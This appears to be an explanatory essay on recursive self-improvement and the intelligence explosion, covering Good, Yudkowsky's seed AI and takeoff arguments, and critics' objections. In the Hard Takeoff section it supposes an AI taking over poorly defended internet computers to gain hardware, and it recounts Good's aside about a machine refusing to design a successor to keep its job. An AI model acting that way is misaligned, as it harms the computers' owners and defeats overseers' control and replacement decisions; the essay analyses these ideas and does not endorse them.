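# Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion: the argument that an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms could trigger runaway progress

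## What the argument claims and where it came from

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI improves whatever makes it good at improving AI. Some writers expect it to cause an intelligence explosion, a self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence to far past the human level. They reason that designing an AI takes intelligence, so an AI that becomes intelligent enough can work on its own design. If it succeeds, the improved AI is a better designer and may find improvements that the earlier version missed. If each round makes enough further improvement possible, progress keeps speeding up without more or smarter people working on it.

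The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky (2008) predicted a fast, local rise in AI capability. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. One AI would end up far smarter than anything else around, and could soon deliver technology that humans would have needed decades to develop. He noted that most critics disputed the speed, while the economist Robin Hanson disputed that a single AI would pull so far ahead.

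### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea that machines might build better machines is about as old as the electronic computer. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could construct a copy of itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) recount his answer in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. He held that machines below a critical level of complexity can only build machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build more complex ones, so that the process "can become explosive". Von Neumann was thinking about construction in general, and he never defined complexity exactly.

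I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, proposed a different kind of threshold. In a 1951 review of D. R. Hartree's book *Calculating Instruments and Machines*, he suggested that a machine would probably pass from being a man's intellectual inferior to his superior once it "could do its own programming". He addressed what might happen beyond that threshold later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind.

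Good concluded that once people had built such a machine, they would never need to invent anything else, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers, including Yudkowsky, have quoted his conclusion without this condition.

Good's argument takes up one paragraph of a long monograph, which is mostly about how a brain or an artificial neural network might store and recall meaning. He called the whole work speculative. He came closest to a number when he guessed that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, a machine at twice the cost would probably be ultraintelligent, but he gave no reason for the factor of two.

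If a machine meets Good's definition, it is better than every human at designing machines, so it could presumably improve on the best machine humans had designed, which is itself. An explosion requires many such improvements, and Good offered no argument about how large the later ones would be. Suppose the second machine is 10 per cent better than the first, the third 5 per cent better than the second, the fourth 2.5 per cent better than the third, and so on. Every machine in this series designs a better one, as Good said, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first.

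Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, single out Good's sentence for this reason. Their growth models show that the explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if a scarce input holds up the loop. The philosopher David Chalmers had already named the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Cunningham (2026) includes the thesis in a dated list of such terms in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Yudkowsky also came to treat the matter as open. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he observed that many people had since "gone on to question Good's unquestionable", and posed the size of the returns as a research problem.

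Good's account also differs from Yudkowsky's later one, which centres on self-modification. Good's machine mostly designs other machines. He mentions self-modification only in an aside about a science fiction story, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

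### Optimisers and the things they produce

Good defined machine intelligence only by comparison with people. Yudkowsky wanted a notion that would also cover evolution, so he used the idea of an optimisation process, meaning anything that reliably finds rare, good designs or plans in a large space of possibilities. His essay *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this with a car whose owner wants to travel. Randomly rearranging the car's parts, or even its atoms, would almost certainly not produce a vehicle, let alone one the owner would like as much as the original. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements are as good as the car. Whatever produced the car found one of them, and for Yudkowsky the power of a mind is its ability to do this.

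The target depends on someone's preferences. A scrap dealer, for example, would be content with most of the jumbled heaps. The search is invention when the space consists of possible designs, and planning when it consists of possible futures.

Natural selection fits the description because it produces efficient replicators. Human engineers also fit it, though their preferences are more complicated. Neither pursues a perfectly consistent goal, and Yudkowsky offers the description as an approximation. It lets him treat the history of life and the history of technology as evidence about AI, although he admits in the same essay that this is "mere analogic reasoning".

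He then separates the object level, meaning the things that are designed, from the meta level, meaning whatever designs them. Before humans appeared, the object level held dinosaurs, butterflies and cats, and the meta level held natural selection. A cat's anatomy is far more complicated than the process that produced it, which is mutation, recombination and reproduction repeated for a very long time. Cats also do a little optimising, because their brains learn, but the learning is lost when the cat dies, so it never accumulates. Such brains can also solve only a narrow range of problems. A beaver builds dams but cannot work out how to build a hive. Humans can solve a wide range of problems and accumulate what they learn, thanks to language and writing. They also work quickly. A programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, whereas natural selection takes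 hundreds of generations to do anything.

Influence between the levels has run almost entirely one way. Natural selection reshapes cats without cats changing how it works. Sexual reproduction is one of the few exceptions. It evolved like any other trait, then changed how evolution proceeded by shuffling genes into new combinations. Yudkowsky points out that sexual reproduction is simple compared with a cat's anatomy, yet biologists organise histories of life around it and a handful of similar events. He gives science the same place in human history, as something that changed how people investigate the world without changing their brains.

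From this he infers that a process able to revise its own meta level thoroughly and continually would be unlike anything since the first replicator. His own account weakens this inference. Natural selection began as an accident and was extremely inefficient, so even crude improvements to it could yield large gains. An AI that human engineers had already worked on for decades would start from a higher point, and its first changes to itself might yield much less.

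### Seed AI and the origin of the phrase

By 2008 Yudkowsky had been writing about such a system for nine years. In *Re: AI* (1999), a message to an e-mail discussion, he said he had invented the term "seed AI" and described it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both its code and its architecture. It would redesign itself to be more intelligent, use that intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it reached the limits of the available hardware or became intelligent enough to build new infrastructure quickly with nanotechnology.

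The phrase "recursive self-improvement" was in use by 2001, when Yudkowsky included it in a glossary entry for "seed AI" in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* and referred readers to his *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, also from 2001. He repeated the definition almost unchanged in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a 2002 manuscript that appeared in a book in 2007. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues consider the phrase's ultimate origin unclear, but think it plausibly began with him.

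In the 2002 manuscript, Yudkowsky also explains what the word "recursive" adds. A weakly self-improving process has an improver that stays roughly constant and a body of content in which some improvements make others easier. Human culture is an example. Each discovery makes others easier, so knowledge grows at an accelerating rate, while the brains that produce it stay much the same. In a strongly self-improving process, improvements to the content also make the improver more intelligent. Yudkowsky knew of no example of this.

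He thought the growth of human culture was a poor guide to the pace of a seed AI, because the AI would start out as a very weak improver. Its progress could be slower than exponential early on and faster later. He expected a long period in which programmers did most of the work. At first the AI could only optimize code, as a compiler does. Later it might take over a significant part of the labour, but progress would still depend almost entirely on human creativity. (Anthropic's description of its own research in 2026, with AI writing most of the code and people choosing the goals, is close to this stage.) He warned that recursive self-improvement was "not a cheap way to achieve AI", because the AI had to be fairly intelligent before the process could begin.

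### Three meanings of recursive self-improvement

The phrase has since spread well beyond seed AI, and people now use it for at least three different things.

In its loosest sense, "recursive self-improvement" covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, as computers do when engineers use them to design chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues remark that this could apply to almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes a somewhat narrower version, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI laboratories, which he calls "prosaic".

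Yudkowsky himself uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI rewriting its cognitive algorithms, such as the one it uses to store memories. In the 2008 post, he complained about people who told him that humanity was already improving itself recursively, and answered, "Inventing science is not rewriting your neural circuitry." Farming, for example, fed more inventors without improving their brains.

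The third use refers to the complete automation of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark wrote with Marina Favaro in June 2026, reserves the phrase for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and adds that "we are not there yet". The existing system trains a new one to take over its job and need not edit itself.

Confusion between these meanings is common. In May 2026 the news site Axios reported on Anthropic's research plans in *Behind the Curtain* and explained recursive self-improvement as AI helping to speed up AI research. The article also reported Clark's forecast of a better than 60 per cent chance that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. A reader could easily take the speed-up as proof that the forecast had begun to come true, but AI could speed up a company's research for years without any model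 fully training its successor.

The 2008 argument depends on the second meaning, an AI rewriting its own algorithms, because its central claim is that the system making the improvements is itself improved. A helpful tool doesn't meet this condition, since its users' brains stay the same. Fully automated research very nearly meets it, because each improved AI designs the next one. The difference is that the improvement comes from training a successor rather than from editing running code.

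Even then, an explosion is not guaranteed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues distinguish AI that can match human researchers at equal cost from "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI capabilities keep speeding up without more people, computing power or other outside inputs. (They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the even stricter case of growth that reaches infinity at a finite date, a more exact definition than Good's.) A company could automate all of its research and still see progress slow if good ideas became scarce faster than the AI got better at finding them.

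Yudkowsky expects an AI that can rewrite its own algorithms to far surpass everything else within weeks or hours. Hanson (2010), in *Is the City-ularity Near?*, compares minds to cities, which work well because people have got many details right. He therefore expects minds to improve gradually rather than leap ahead through one grand redesign. Some sceptics doubt that being smarter makes an AI much better at producing still smarter AI. In the version Yudkowsky labels the "intelligence fizzle", each equal gain in performance requires exponentially more effort than the one before. Others, including Favaro and Clark, look for the self-improvement loop inside AI companies, where AI systems would take over the coding, then the experiments, and perhaps eventually the choice of experiments.

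## How self-redesign merges the optimiser with what it optimises

Farming put about a hundred times as many human brains to work without changing the brains themselves. In June 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism* how much such a change should count in a history of optimisation. By December, Yudkowsky had a scheme for sorting these changes, which divides the causes behind any solved problem into five levels. He used it to explain why an AI that redesigns itself would differ from a civilisation that invents farming or science.

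### Five levels behind a bridge

Suppose an engineer is designing a bridge. The bridge is the object level, the particular problem she is working on. She solves it using what she knows about gravity and the strength of steel, which is the knowledge level. People learned those things through science and mathematics, which are discoveries about how to discover and make up the metaknowledge level. The algorithms her brain uses for all of this are the cognitive level. She doesn't see how they work. For instance, she knows what she is looking at, but not how her visual cortex recognises it. The metacognitive level is the process that built those algorithms, which for humans is natural selection.

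Yudkowsky describes the levels as a tree of causes with the metacognitive level at the root. A change near the root matters more because it affects everything that branches from it. For example, a more accurate figure for the strength of steel improves steel bridges, while a better way of running experiments improves many such figures. A better memory would help an engineer with all of this and with whatever she worked on next.

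He then imagines an AI, more sophisticated than any that existed in 2008, whose task is to write a chess program.

| Level | An engineer designs a bridge | An AI writes a chess program |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | Natural selection | The programmers who wrote the AI |
| Cognitive | The brain's algorithms for seeing, remembering and reasoning | The AI's own algorithms for such work |
| Metaknowledge | Science and mathematics | Methods for attacking programming problems |
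| Knowledge | Gravity, the strength of steel | The rules of chess, ways of searching through moves and replies |
| Object | The bridge | The chess program |

The AI's cognitive algorithms were once its programmers' object-level problem, just as the chess program is now the AI's. Designing a mind is therefore ordinary object-level work, though so far the mind has always belonged to something other than the designer.

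Yudkowsky calls the boundaries between levels semi-arbitrary and grants that in an AI the line between knowledge and cognitive algorithms is blurred in theory. A commenter on his post gave the example of an AI that had learned to recognise dog breeds. It could trace how it does so and write the procedure into its own code, which would turn a piece of knowledge into a cognitive algorithm.

The argument depends less on sharp boundaries than on the power of the cognitive level, which Yudkowsky thinks people underrate because they cannot observe it in themselves. Early AI researchers wrote down what they knew about being a scientist and put it into programs, but this did not produce a scientist. In a July 2006 e-mail exchange with Eric Baum, who wrote *What is Thought?*, Yudkowsky compared such instructions to levers on a machine. Advice to try to falsify one's theories may teach a person something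 important, but it does nothing when carved on a rock.

He explained the modest effect of computer tools in the same way. If the designer of a word processor expects it to make writers 20 per cent more productive, but has overestimated tenfold how much of their effort goes into dealing with the typewriter, the real gain is 2 per cent. The software doesn't improve the parts of the brain that come up with sentences and arguments.

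Baum gave culture more of the credit. He thought language had let people hand down ways of thinking and improve them over generations, and that this was enough to explain the gap between humans and apes. Yudkowsky conceded that much of the human mind's software might be cultural. He still thought the circuitry mattered a lot, since Kanzi, a bonobo who had picked up parts of human culture, remained far below human intellectual ability. One bonobo is too little evidence to determine how much each contributes. If Baum is right, though, rewriting the cognitive level would yield less than Yudkowsky expects, and improving what the AI knows would yield more.

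### An AI rewrites its memory

In Yudkowsky's main example, the AI's task is instead to write a better algorithm than X for storing, associating and retrieving memories. X is the algorithm the AI uses to store its own memories.

The AI begins as it would with the chess program, using what it knows about storing data, its methods for solving programming problems, and its existing cognitive algorithms. These algorithms include X, which it needs to keep track of its ideas while it works. Suppose it finds a better algorithm, X+1. If it had written a chess program, it would have handed the program over and carried on unchanged. But X+1 does a job that the AI's own code also has to do, so the AI can rewrite that code to use X+1. From then on, it remembers using an algorithm it designed. If its next assignment is to improve on X+1, it will use X+1 to do so.

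Yudkowsky concludes that the AI's metacognitive level "has now collapsed to identity with the AI's object level". This can't be literally true of any one moment. X helped to design X+1, and X+1 had no part in its own design. Write Aₙ for all the cognitive algorithms in the AI's nth version, and D(Aₙ) for what those algorithms produce when the AI applies them to its own design. Then

Aₙ₊₁ = D(Aₙ).

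The version on the left is always one later than the version on the right, so the process loops through successive versions. When the AI writes chess programs, by contrast, A stays the same however many it writes. Self-redesign merges the roles of building the mind and using it, which used to belong to different things. Now one system does each in turn.

The question of what counts as the same AI points to the same reading. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), Yampolskiy observes that after enough rounds new code may have replaced most of the original, and asks what "self" would then refer to. He suggests the term "recursive source-code improvement" instead, and describes the AI as trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. A commenter on the 2008 post had similarly found it easier to think of an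 AI that designs the next AI with itself as the template. On this view, editing its running code and building a successor have much the same structure, as long as the successor takes over the design work. Yampolskiy's condition that the goals stay the same also matters, because a successor with other goals might have no interest in designing a third version.

The loop can also cover only a small part of the AI. After the swap, the AI has written its own memory algorithm, but everything else is still the programmers' work. A better memory might help the AI improve its planning, and better planning might help it improve its memory again. While the AI has written only a few of its components, these further gains will probably be much smaller than what the programmers contribute.

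Another commenter asked whether a person who altered the genes that build the brain would be doing the same kind of recursion. Yudkowsky did not deny that it was recursion, but he answered that the returns would be slow, because people have little insight into how genes affect brains, the brain is a messy starting point, and every round takes eighteen years while the children grow up. His argument therefore relies on the AI understanding its own design and getting through each round quickly, as well as on the loop being closed. His further claim that such a loop must either fizzle out or explode does not follow from its structure.

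### What evolution, science and farming left in place

A protected level is a part of a system that does optimising work but is never changed by it. Yudkowsky calls this a "protected interpreter" in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*. In computing, an interpreter is a program that runs other programs and is normally not changed by them.

In evolution, the protected level is the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection, and in science it is the brain. Whoever first worked out Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising beliefs based on evidence, could not rewrite their own mind to follow it. Adaptations and discoveries still make others possible, and Yudkowsky compares the process to a search that jumps from island to island. Good islands tend to lie near better ones, so progress can accelerate, but the way the search jumps stays the same.

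Farming is harder to classify. In the June exchange, Yudkowsky traced its effects through several stages. When people learned to sow seeds and told their children, this did not yet affect how anyone optimised. Later there were many more people, who perhaps thought slightly worse because they were badly nourished. Once farmers grew a surplus, tax collectors took it, which led to governments, cities and specialised professions, and people in the cities then invented writing. Yudkowsky allows that farming "may have hit back to the meta level in that sense", meaning that it supported more thinking. It did so by adding brains, which he would class as an increase in optimisation resources. Each brain used its resources about as efficiently as before, or less so.

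Sex, which shuffles genes, and writing, which preserves what people learn, came closer to changing the optimiser, but they are only partial exceptions. Selection remained blind after sex evolved, and literacy does not change the brain in any respect that Yudkowsky thinks important.

Other cases did not fit neatly into his categories. Cells force a group of genes to share a fate, which makes specialisation worthwhile, but they do not quite alter the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection. He called it a matter of taste whether they count as a change to the meta level. DNA separates information storage from the chemistry that uses it, which opens up an enormous range of new designs. He remarked that if this was enough to count as a meta-level change, his abstractions were "already breaking down".

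Changes to the optimiser have been rare in evolution, which Yudkowsky explains without assuming that they are difficult to make. A mutation spreads only if it benefits its carriers within the next couple of generations. Speeding up evolution a thousand generations later does not help it survive. An AI could choose a change for the sake of improvements it expected to make much later. If so, the rarity of such changes in evolution is weak evidence of how many an AI would find.

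Two commenters denied that the human brain had been a protected level. One of them, Pearson, pointed out that people grow new cells in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, and that blind people who read Braille come to devote more of the brain to their fingers. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the brain's rules for adapting were constant, even if its connections changed. Pearson answered that nobody knew whether the rules were constant either. Pearson's objection to the word "constant" is fair, but Yudkowsky's contrast still holds, because adapting to Braille does not involve searching for a better way to adapt.

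Tim Tyler thought the loop had closed millions of years ago, since people choose their mates with their brains and so influence the brains of the next generation. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine a cavewoman who falls in love with a man because she foresees that a slight mutation in his visual cortex, useless in itself, will make other useful mutations possible. No one chooses a mate this way. Tyler is right that intelligence has influenced how brains are made, but it has done so without deliberately designing them.

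Even a thoroughly self-modifying AI would at first run on machine code it had not changed, and it could never change the laws of physics. Yudkowsky doesn't count these against it, because they do none of the optimising. The laws of physics, for example, do not select one memory algorithm over another. A human brain, by contrast, does much optimising itself and makes its own mistakes regardless of what the person has learned.

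### The argument as five premises

Yudkowsky did not set the argument out as a list, but it needs at least these premises.

1. The AI's cognitive algorithms are separate enough for it to change one of them.
2. The AI can tell a better algorithm from a worse one.
3. It can install the better algorithm without breaking itself.
4. The gain carries over to its skill at redesigning itself.
5. No fixed part of the system still does the optimising.

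If all five hold, each version of the AI will be a better designer than the one before, but this doesn't yet establish how much better it will be or how soon it will arrive.

An AI cannot take out one of its algorithms if they are not separate from each other. According to Soares and Bensinger in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Yudkowsky's best guess when he wrote the post was an AI that would look small, clean and well understood compared with the products of deep learning. Deep learning has since produced large, opaque systems by automatically adjusting the numbers in a network, and nobody writes their memory routines by hand. Soares and Bensinger maintain that the argument survives, because its main conclusion was that a sufficiently smart AI would quickly leave humans far behind, not that the first powerful AI would have this clean design. They do accept that an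 AI with a tangled enough mind might become extremely dangerous before it could work out its own design.

One reader objected that they had rewritten history, since the Singularity Institute had intended to build just such a self-rewriting AI. The objection has force for the memory example, which does depend on a part that the AI can identify and replace. A deep-learning system would probably have to work less directly, by devising a better architecture or training method and using it to produce a successor with a better memory. The process would still be recursive, but every round would include a training run, and the AI might not know why its successor was better.

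### Judging and installing a change

Hal Finney, a professional programmer who commented on the 2008 post, asked of the improved memory algorithm, "better by what measure?" It might store memories better but retrieve them worse, or give better answers but take longer. He added that there were few standard algorithms he would expect to improve significantly himself. He was also unsure whether the hard part was discovering how an intelligent memory works at all, after which any competent programmer could improve it, or whether improving it would take a genius.

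Yudkowsky replied that he was imagining a fairly sophisticated Friendly AI, his term for an AI designed to have goals that are good for people. Such an AI would have something like an internal economy, with expected progress towards its goals as the common measure of value. If it used any computing time on memory, it would have beliefs about why remembering was useful and which other tasks depended on it. It could therefore compare the value of speed with the value of accuracy. An AI without this insight would find it harder to rewrite itself, and he expected human programmers to do most of the work at that stage.

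To see how much the reply assumes, suppose that X+1 retrieves memories in half the time but loses one in every hundred. That could be an excellent trade-off for an AI that plays fast chess, but a terrible one for an AI that spends a month on a large program, if the lost memory is the reason for an early design decision. To weigh speed against lost memories correctly, the AI needs to understand well how its memory contributes to everything else it does, including work it has not yet attempted. Another commenter noted that human programmers make trade-offs like this all the time, and that a superhuman AI should be at least as good at them. This is reasonable for an AI that is already superhuman, but it doesn't help much with the earlier stage, when an AI has to become superhuman by making these judgements well.

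Yampolskiy raises the same difficulty about measurement in general. Programmers can compare two versions of a single-purpose algorithm by speed or error rate. With general-purpose intelligence, a gain in one area may come with a loss in another, so it is hard to say whether the new version is better overall. He proposes intelligence tests adapted for machines as an approximation. If an AI cannot tell better versions from worse ones, by these tests or otherwise, it may keep rewriting itself, but its abilities could drift or decline while it misjudges the changes as improvements.

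A commenter named Drucker doubted that the AI could install X+1, even if X+1 was better. He argued that only a trivial program can have its pieces replaced while it is running. He described the brain as a mass of interconnecting systems, none of which could be upgraded by itself. He expected that an AI modifying its own mind would proceed slowly and leave "far more dead AIs than live ones". He recognised that a highly modular AI, built from parts with clean boundaries, would be easier to modify, but he thought early AIs were unlikely to be built that way because modular systems are inefficient.

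Yudkowsky answered that plenty of software is written to allow modular upgrades. An AI with insight into its own algorithms would not change them at random and see what survived, as evolution does. He agreed that a badly written AI might start out as the mess Drucker described, in which case it would gain much less from self-improvement and would probably stay inert.

Other commenters described how an AI could modify itself in practice. Telephone switches and network routers accept upgrades while they run, because they can rarely be shut down, and the AI could restart itself if it had to. One commenter also suggested a way around the inefficiency of modular systems. Programmers can write source code in clean modules and let a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, merge them into code that is tangled but efficient. The AI would edit the modules and compile them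 again.

These replies refute Drucker's claim that such swaps are impossible in general, but they are less convincing about minds. When engineers upgrade a router, they know what the new part has to do for the rest of the system. X+1 might change which memories come to mind in a given situation, and with them the AI's plans and perhaps its goals, even if the code ran without error. The AI could reduce the danger by modifying a copy of itself and keeping the original, so that a failed copy would waste little more than computing time. But it would have to test the copy, and some faults might appear only after months of work. If installation is risky, then, it would probably slow the loop, and the tests would occasionally miss a bad change.

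### Whether the gain reaches the designer

Finney also asked whether a better memory algorithm would start a cycle of self-improvement, or whether the AI would resemble an optimising compiler, which can make its own operations faster without becoming smarter.

An optimising compiler makes the programs it translates run faster without changing what they do. If it compiles its own source code, the result is a faster compiler that applies the same optimisations, so a second pass produces the same output as the first. Yudkowsky, who had discussed this case a week before Finney's comment, noted a small exception. If the compiler normally runs out of time before trying every optimisation available to it, a version that is 20 per cent faster will get through more of them on the next pass. If each extra gain is a fifth of the one before, the compiler will be 24 per cent faster than the original after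 two passes and 24.8 per cent faster after three, but never more than 25 per cent faster. Yampolskiy gives a similar illustration, in which the first pass gains perhaps 20 per cent, the second 3 per cent, and later passes almost nothing.

So replacing memory algorithm X with X+1 may or may not help the AI find further improvements. If X+1 only retrieves the same memories sooner, the AI is in much the same position as the compiler that runs out of time. If X+1 also connects facts that X would have left apart, the AI may notice possible changes to its own design that it would otherwise have missed, and one of them could be X+2. Yudkowsky doesn't specify in his example which kind of improvement X+1 is. He illustrated the difference with an imaginary computer mouse that raised Engelbart's IQ by one point with every click. A real mouse made some of Engelbart's work easier but didn't make him any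 better at inventing the next device.

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, separates speed from ability for the same reason. He calculates that ten years after the first human-level AI, if hardware kept improving as it had, the same software would run a thousand times as fast. It could read a book in one second and write one in a few hours, yet there might still be ideas it would never have. Chimpanzees learn a great deal, he notes, but however long they work, they will never build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee. By 2007 many researchers dismissed unlimited self-improvement as the "bootstrap fallacy", because every system they had built to improve itself had stalled at a low level. Hall thought they were generalising from brains and systems below some threshold of ability. He had no example of a machine above that threshold, but he believed the scientific community was above it, since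 he saw no upper limit on what science could learn in the long run.

Yudkowsky's most distinctive premise is that no fixed part still does the optimising, but his argument does not need a premise that strong. Baum had questioned it in the 2006 e-mails. He described a system in which many modules bid for control and an auctioneer, a simple piece of fixed code that contains almost no knowledge, picks the highest bid. Baum argued that engineers could make such a system as intelligent as they liked by improving the modules without changing the auctioneer. Yudkowsky replied that the argument about top levels had little to do with recursive self-improvement, because an agent could turn its entire intelligence on itself, whichever layer contributed most to that intelligence. In effect, he accepted that some fixed parts are harmless to his argument, even when they make choices.

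Baum also said he could see no real distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. Yudkowsky told him to try thinking his neurons into running at 200 million cycles a second instead of 200. Yudkowsky called this a cheap shot but a valid one, because it showed how much a mind cannot do if it can change only what it knows. He expected changes to the brain's algorithms to be worth at least as much as changes to its hardware, though he said they were harder to explain.

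Some fixed parts of an AI could limit its self-improvement. Every learner needs an inductive bias, a set of built-in leanings that lets it generalise from limited experience. Hall sets out the objection that a stronger bias makes a learner faster but reduces the range of things it can learn. An AI that could not revise its own bias would have a protected level in the full sense, because the bias would decide which designs it ever considered. Hall answers that an individual may be stuck with the wrong bias, but a scientific community tries out many. He infers that unlimited self-improvement would require a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, and that this would slow any takeoff.

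The test an AI uses to judge its own changes can also be a protected level. Baum's auctioneer needs no intelligence as long as the bids reflect each module's actual worth. If the bids instead reflect scores on a fixed memory test, the system will get better at the test, and no module below the auctioneer can correct the standard it uses to choose. An AI could rewrite all its other code and still have this limit.

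## The claim that recursion either fizzles out or explodes

An AI that redesigns itself might run out of improvements after a few rounds, as an optimising compiler does, or it might find them faster and faster. In December 2008 Yudkowsky argued that these two outcomes were far more likely than anything in between. He expected a self-improving AI either to make almost no progress by itself or to "go FOOM", his slang for suddenly leaping past everything else. He reached this view by comparing self-improvement with reinvested interest, and his main evidence was the evolution of the human brain.

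### What makes an optimiser fast

Yudkowsky divides an optimiser's speed into three parts. The slope is the number and quality of improvements near the designs the optimiser is considering. Its resources are the computing power, data and trials it can use to find them. Its efficiency is how well it uses those resources, which depends on how its mind works and what it knows.

A team designing an aeroplane, for example, faces a steep slope while the prototype still has obvious flaws. A second wind tunnel adds to the team's resources, and a course in aerodynamics raises its efficiency a little. An AI that rewrites its own algorithms could raise its efficiency a great deal and would then apply that higher efficiency to the next rewrite.

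Progress can also speed up when the optimiser stays the same. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (November 2008), Yudkowsky describes cascades, in which one improvement brings others within reach. He guesses that this is how humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees. Modelling other individuals may have helped our ancestors to model themselves, which may have helped with language. Language would have made politics possible, and politics would have rewarded those who could outwit their rivals. None of this required natural selection to work faster. He admits that the fossil record doesn't show what came first.

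An insight, in his sense, is a piece of knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. Evolution rarely finds anything like it. The ribosome, which builds a cell's proteins, comes close, because it can make many more proteins than it did when it first evolved. But insights don't repeat, so nobody can use Newton's method again to get a calculus twice as powerful. Hanson replied that most insights probably have a narrow scope and only a few have a wide one. If he is right, an insight would usually give an AI a modest improvement, and a large improvement would depend on finding one of the rare insights with a wide scope.

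### A chain reaction and a bond

A cycle is a cascade in which the same kind of step repeats, with each round's output becoming the next round's input. Yudkowsky's example is the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons from one split atom that split another.

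Fermi's reactor ran at a k of 1.0006, at which 1,000 neutrons become about 1,800 after a thousand generations and about 400,000 after ten thousand. At a k of 0.9994, they dwindle to about 550 after a thousand generations and to two or three after ten thousand. A difference in k of roughly a tenth of one per cent determines whether the reaction grows or dies out. Fermi's team pulled out a control rod in stages, and the radiation rose and levelled off each time until the last pull, of twelve inches, after which it kept climbing.

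For an AI, k would be the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky calls this analogy inexact. Uranium atoms all split in much the same way, whereas an AI has to invent something new each time, so its k could change from round to round.

The value of k also doesn't determine how fast growth happens. As Yudkowsky explained in the 2013 report, the output of Fermi's reactor doubled only every two minutes, because it depended on a small share of neutrons that emerge after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that crosses the threshold could likewise improve slowly or very quickly, depending on how long each round of improvement takes.

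His other comparison is a $100 bond that pays 10 per cent interest a year. An owner who spends the interest receives $300 over thirty years, while one who uses it to buy more bonds ends up with about $1,745.

Yudkowsky expresses the change as a move from

y = f(t)

to

dy/dt = f(y).

If the owner spends the interest, the total return y after time t is y = mt, where m is a constant, so it grows in a straight line. If the owner reinvests it, y grows at a rate proportional to its current size, dy/dt = my. This gives exponential growth, y = e^(mt) for a starting value of 1.

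A bank guarantees that twice the money in a bond earns twice the interest, but there is no guarantee that an AI twice as capable will improve itself twice as fast. Writing f(y) = my for an AI therefore assumes an answer to the question that Good left open. Yudkowsky himself warned that he did "not think you can really solve equations like this" to describe a self-improving AI. He used them to show why past trends might mislead, since the future would contain a feedback loop that the past did not.

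### Why he expected a stall or an explosion

Yudkowsky summarised history as two stages. Natural selection, working at a constant rate, improved brains at a steady or slightly rising pace. Human brains, which hardly changed, then produced knowledge at an exponential or slightly faster pace. He asked what would happen if that knowledge were used to improve the brains themselves.

A toy model, which is not his, shows why this might matter. Intelligence I and knowledge K both start at 1, and knowledge grows at the rate I × K. If I never changes, K grows exponentially. If intelligence also grows at the rate I × K, both quantities explode, reaching infinity at time 1, even though the rule for knowledge growth is the same.

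The loop can also stall if a weak AI uses up the few improvements it is able to find, as happened to EURISKO, a program from around 1980 that revised its own rules of thumb. Yudkowsky thought that once programmers had pushed an AI far enough for its own improvements to set off others, only "exactly the right law of diminishing returns" would produce a gradual rise, or soft takeoff. He compared this to flying through an extremely narrow keyhole. He was tempted to say that history ruled it out, but he allowed for exceptions. For instance, intelligent designers might meet diminishing returns where blind evolution had not.

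His next post, *Hard Takeoff*, added reasons to expect sudden jumps. One is that an AI could quickly acquire much more hardware. Suppose an AI running on a thousand processors is still improving, but needs fifty years to carry out the changes it has planned. It then rents a much larger cluster, or takes over poorly defended computers on the internet. Even if ten thousand times as much computing power made it only ten times as fast, the fifty years would shrink to five. Later improvements would also run on the larger system, so each would be more likely to lead to others, just as adding uranium to a reactor raises k.

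Yudkowsky also thought that nobody knew how to use the speed of existing computers for thinking. A neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, while a processor in 2008 ran two billion cycles a second. He suspected that with the right software, a medium-sized cluster could think much faster than a person, even if it had less total computing power than a brain.

He expected another jump when an AI became able to do AI theory as human researchers do. It could then rewrite *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a leading AI textbook, as well as its own source code. He placed the fastest part of the explosion after this point, although smaller self-improvements might help the AI reach it.

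Yudkowsky doubted that any mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff with so many possible jumps and bottlenecks, and he made only qualitative forecasts. In a comment on the post, Phil Goetz argued that this undercut the keyhole claim, because without quantitative predictions Yudkowsky could not say that the explosion might take an hour or a day but not six months.

### The evidence from hominid evolution

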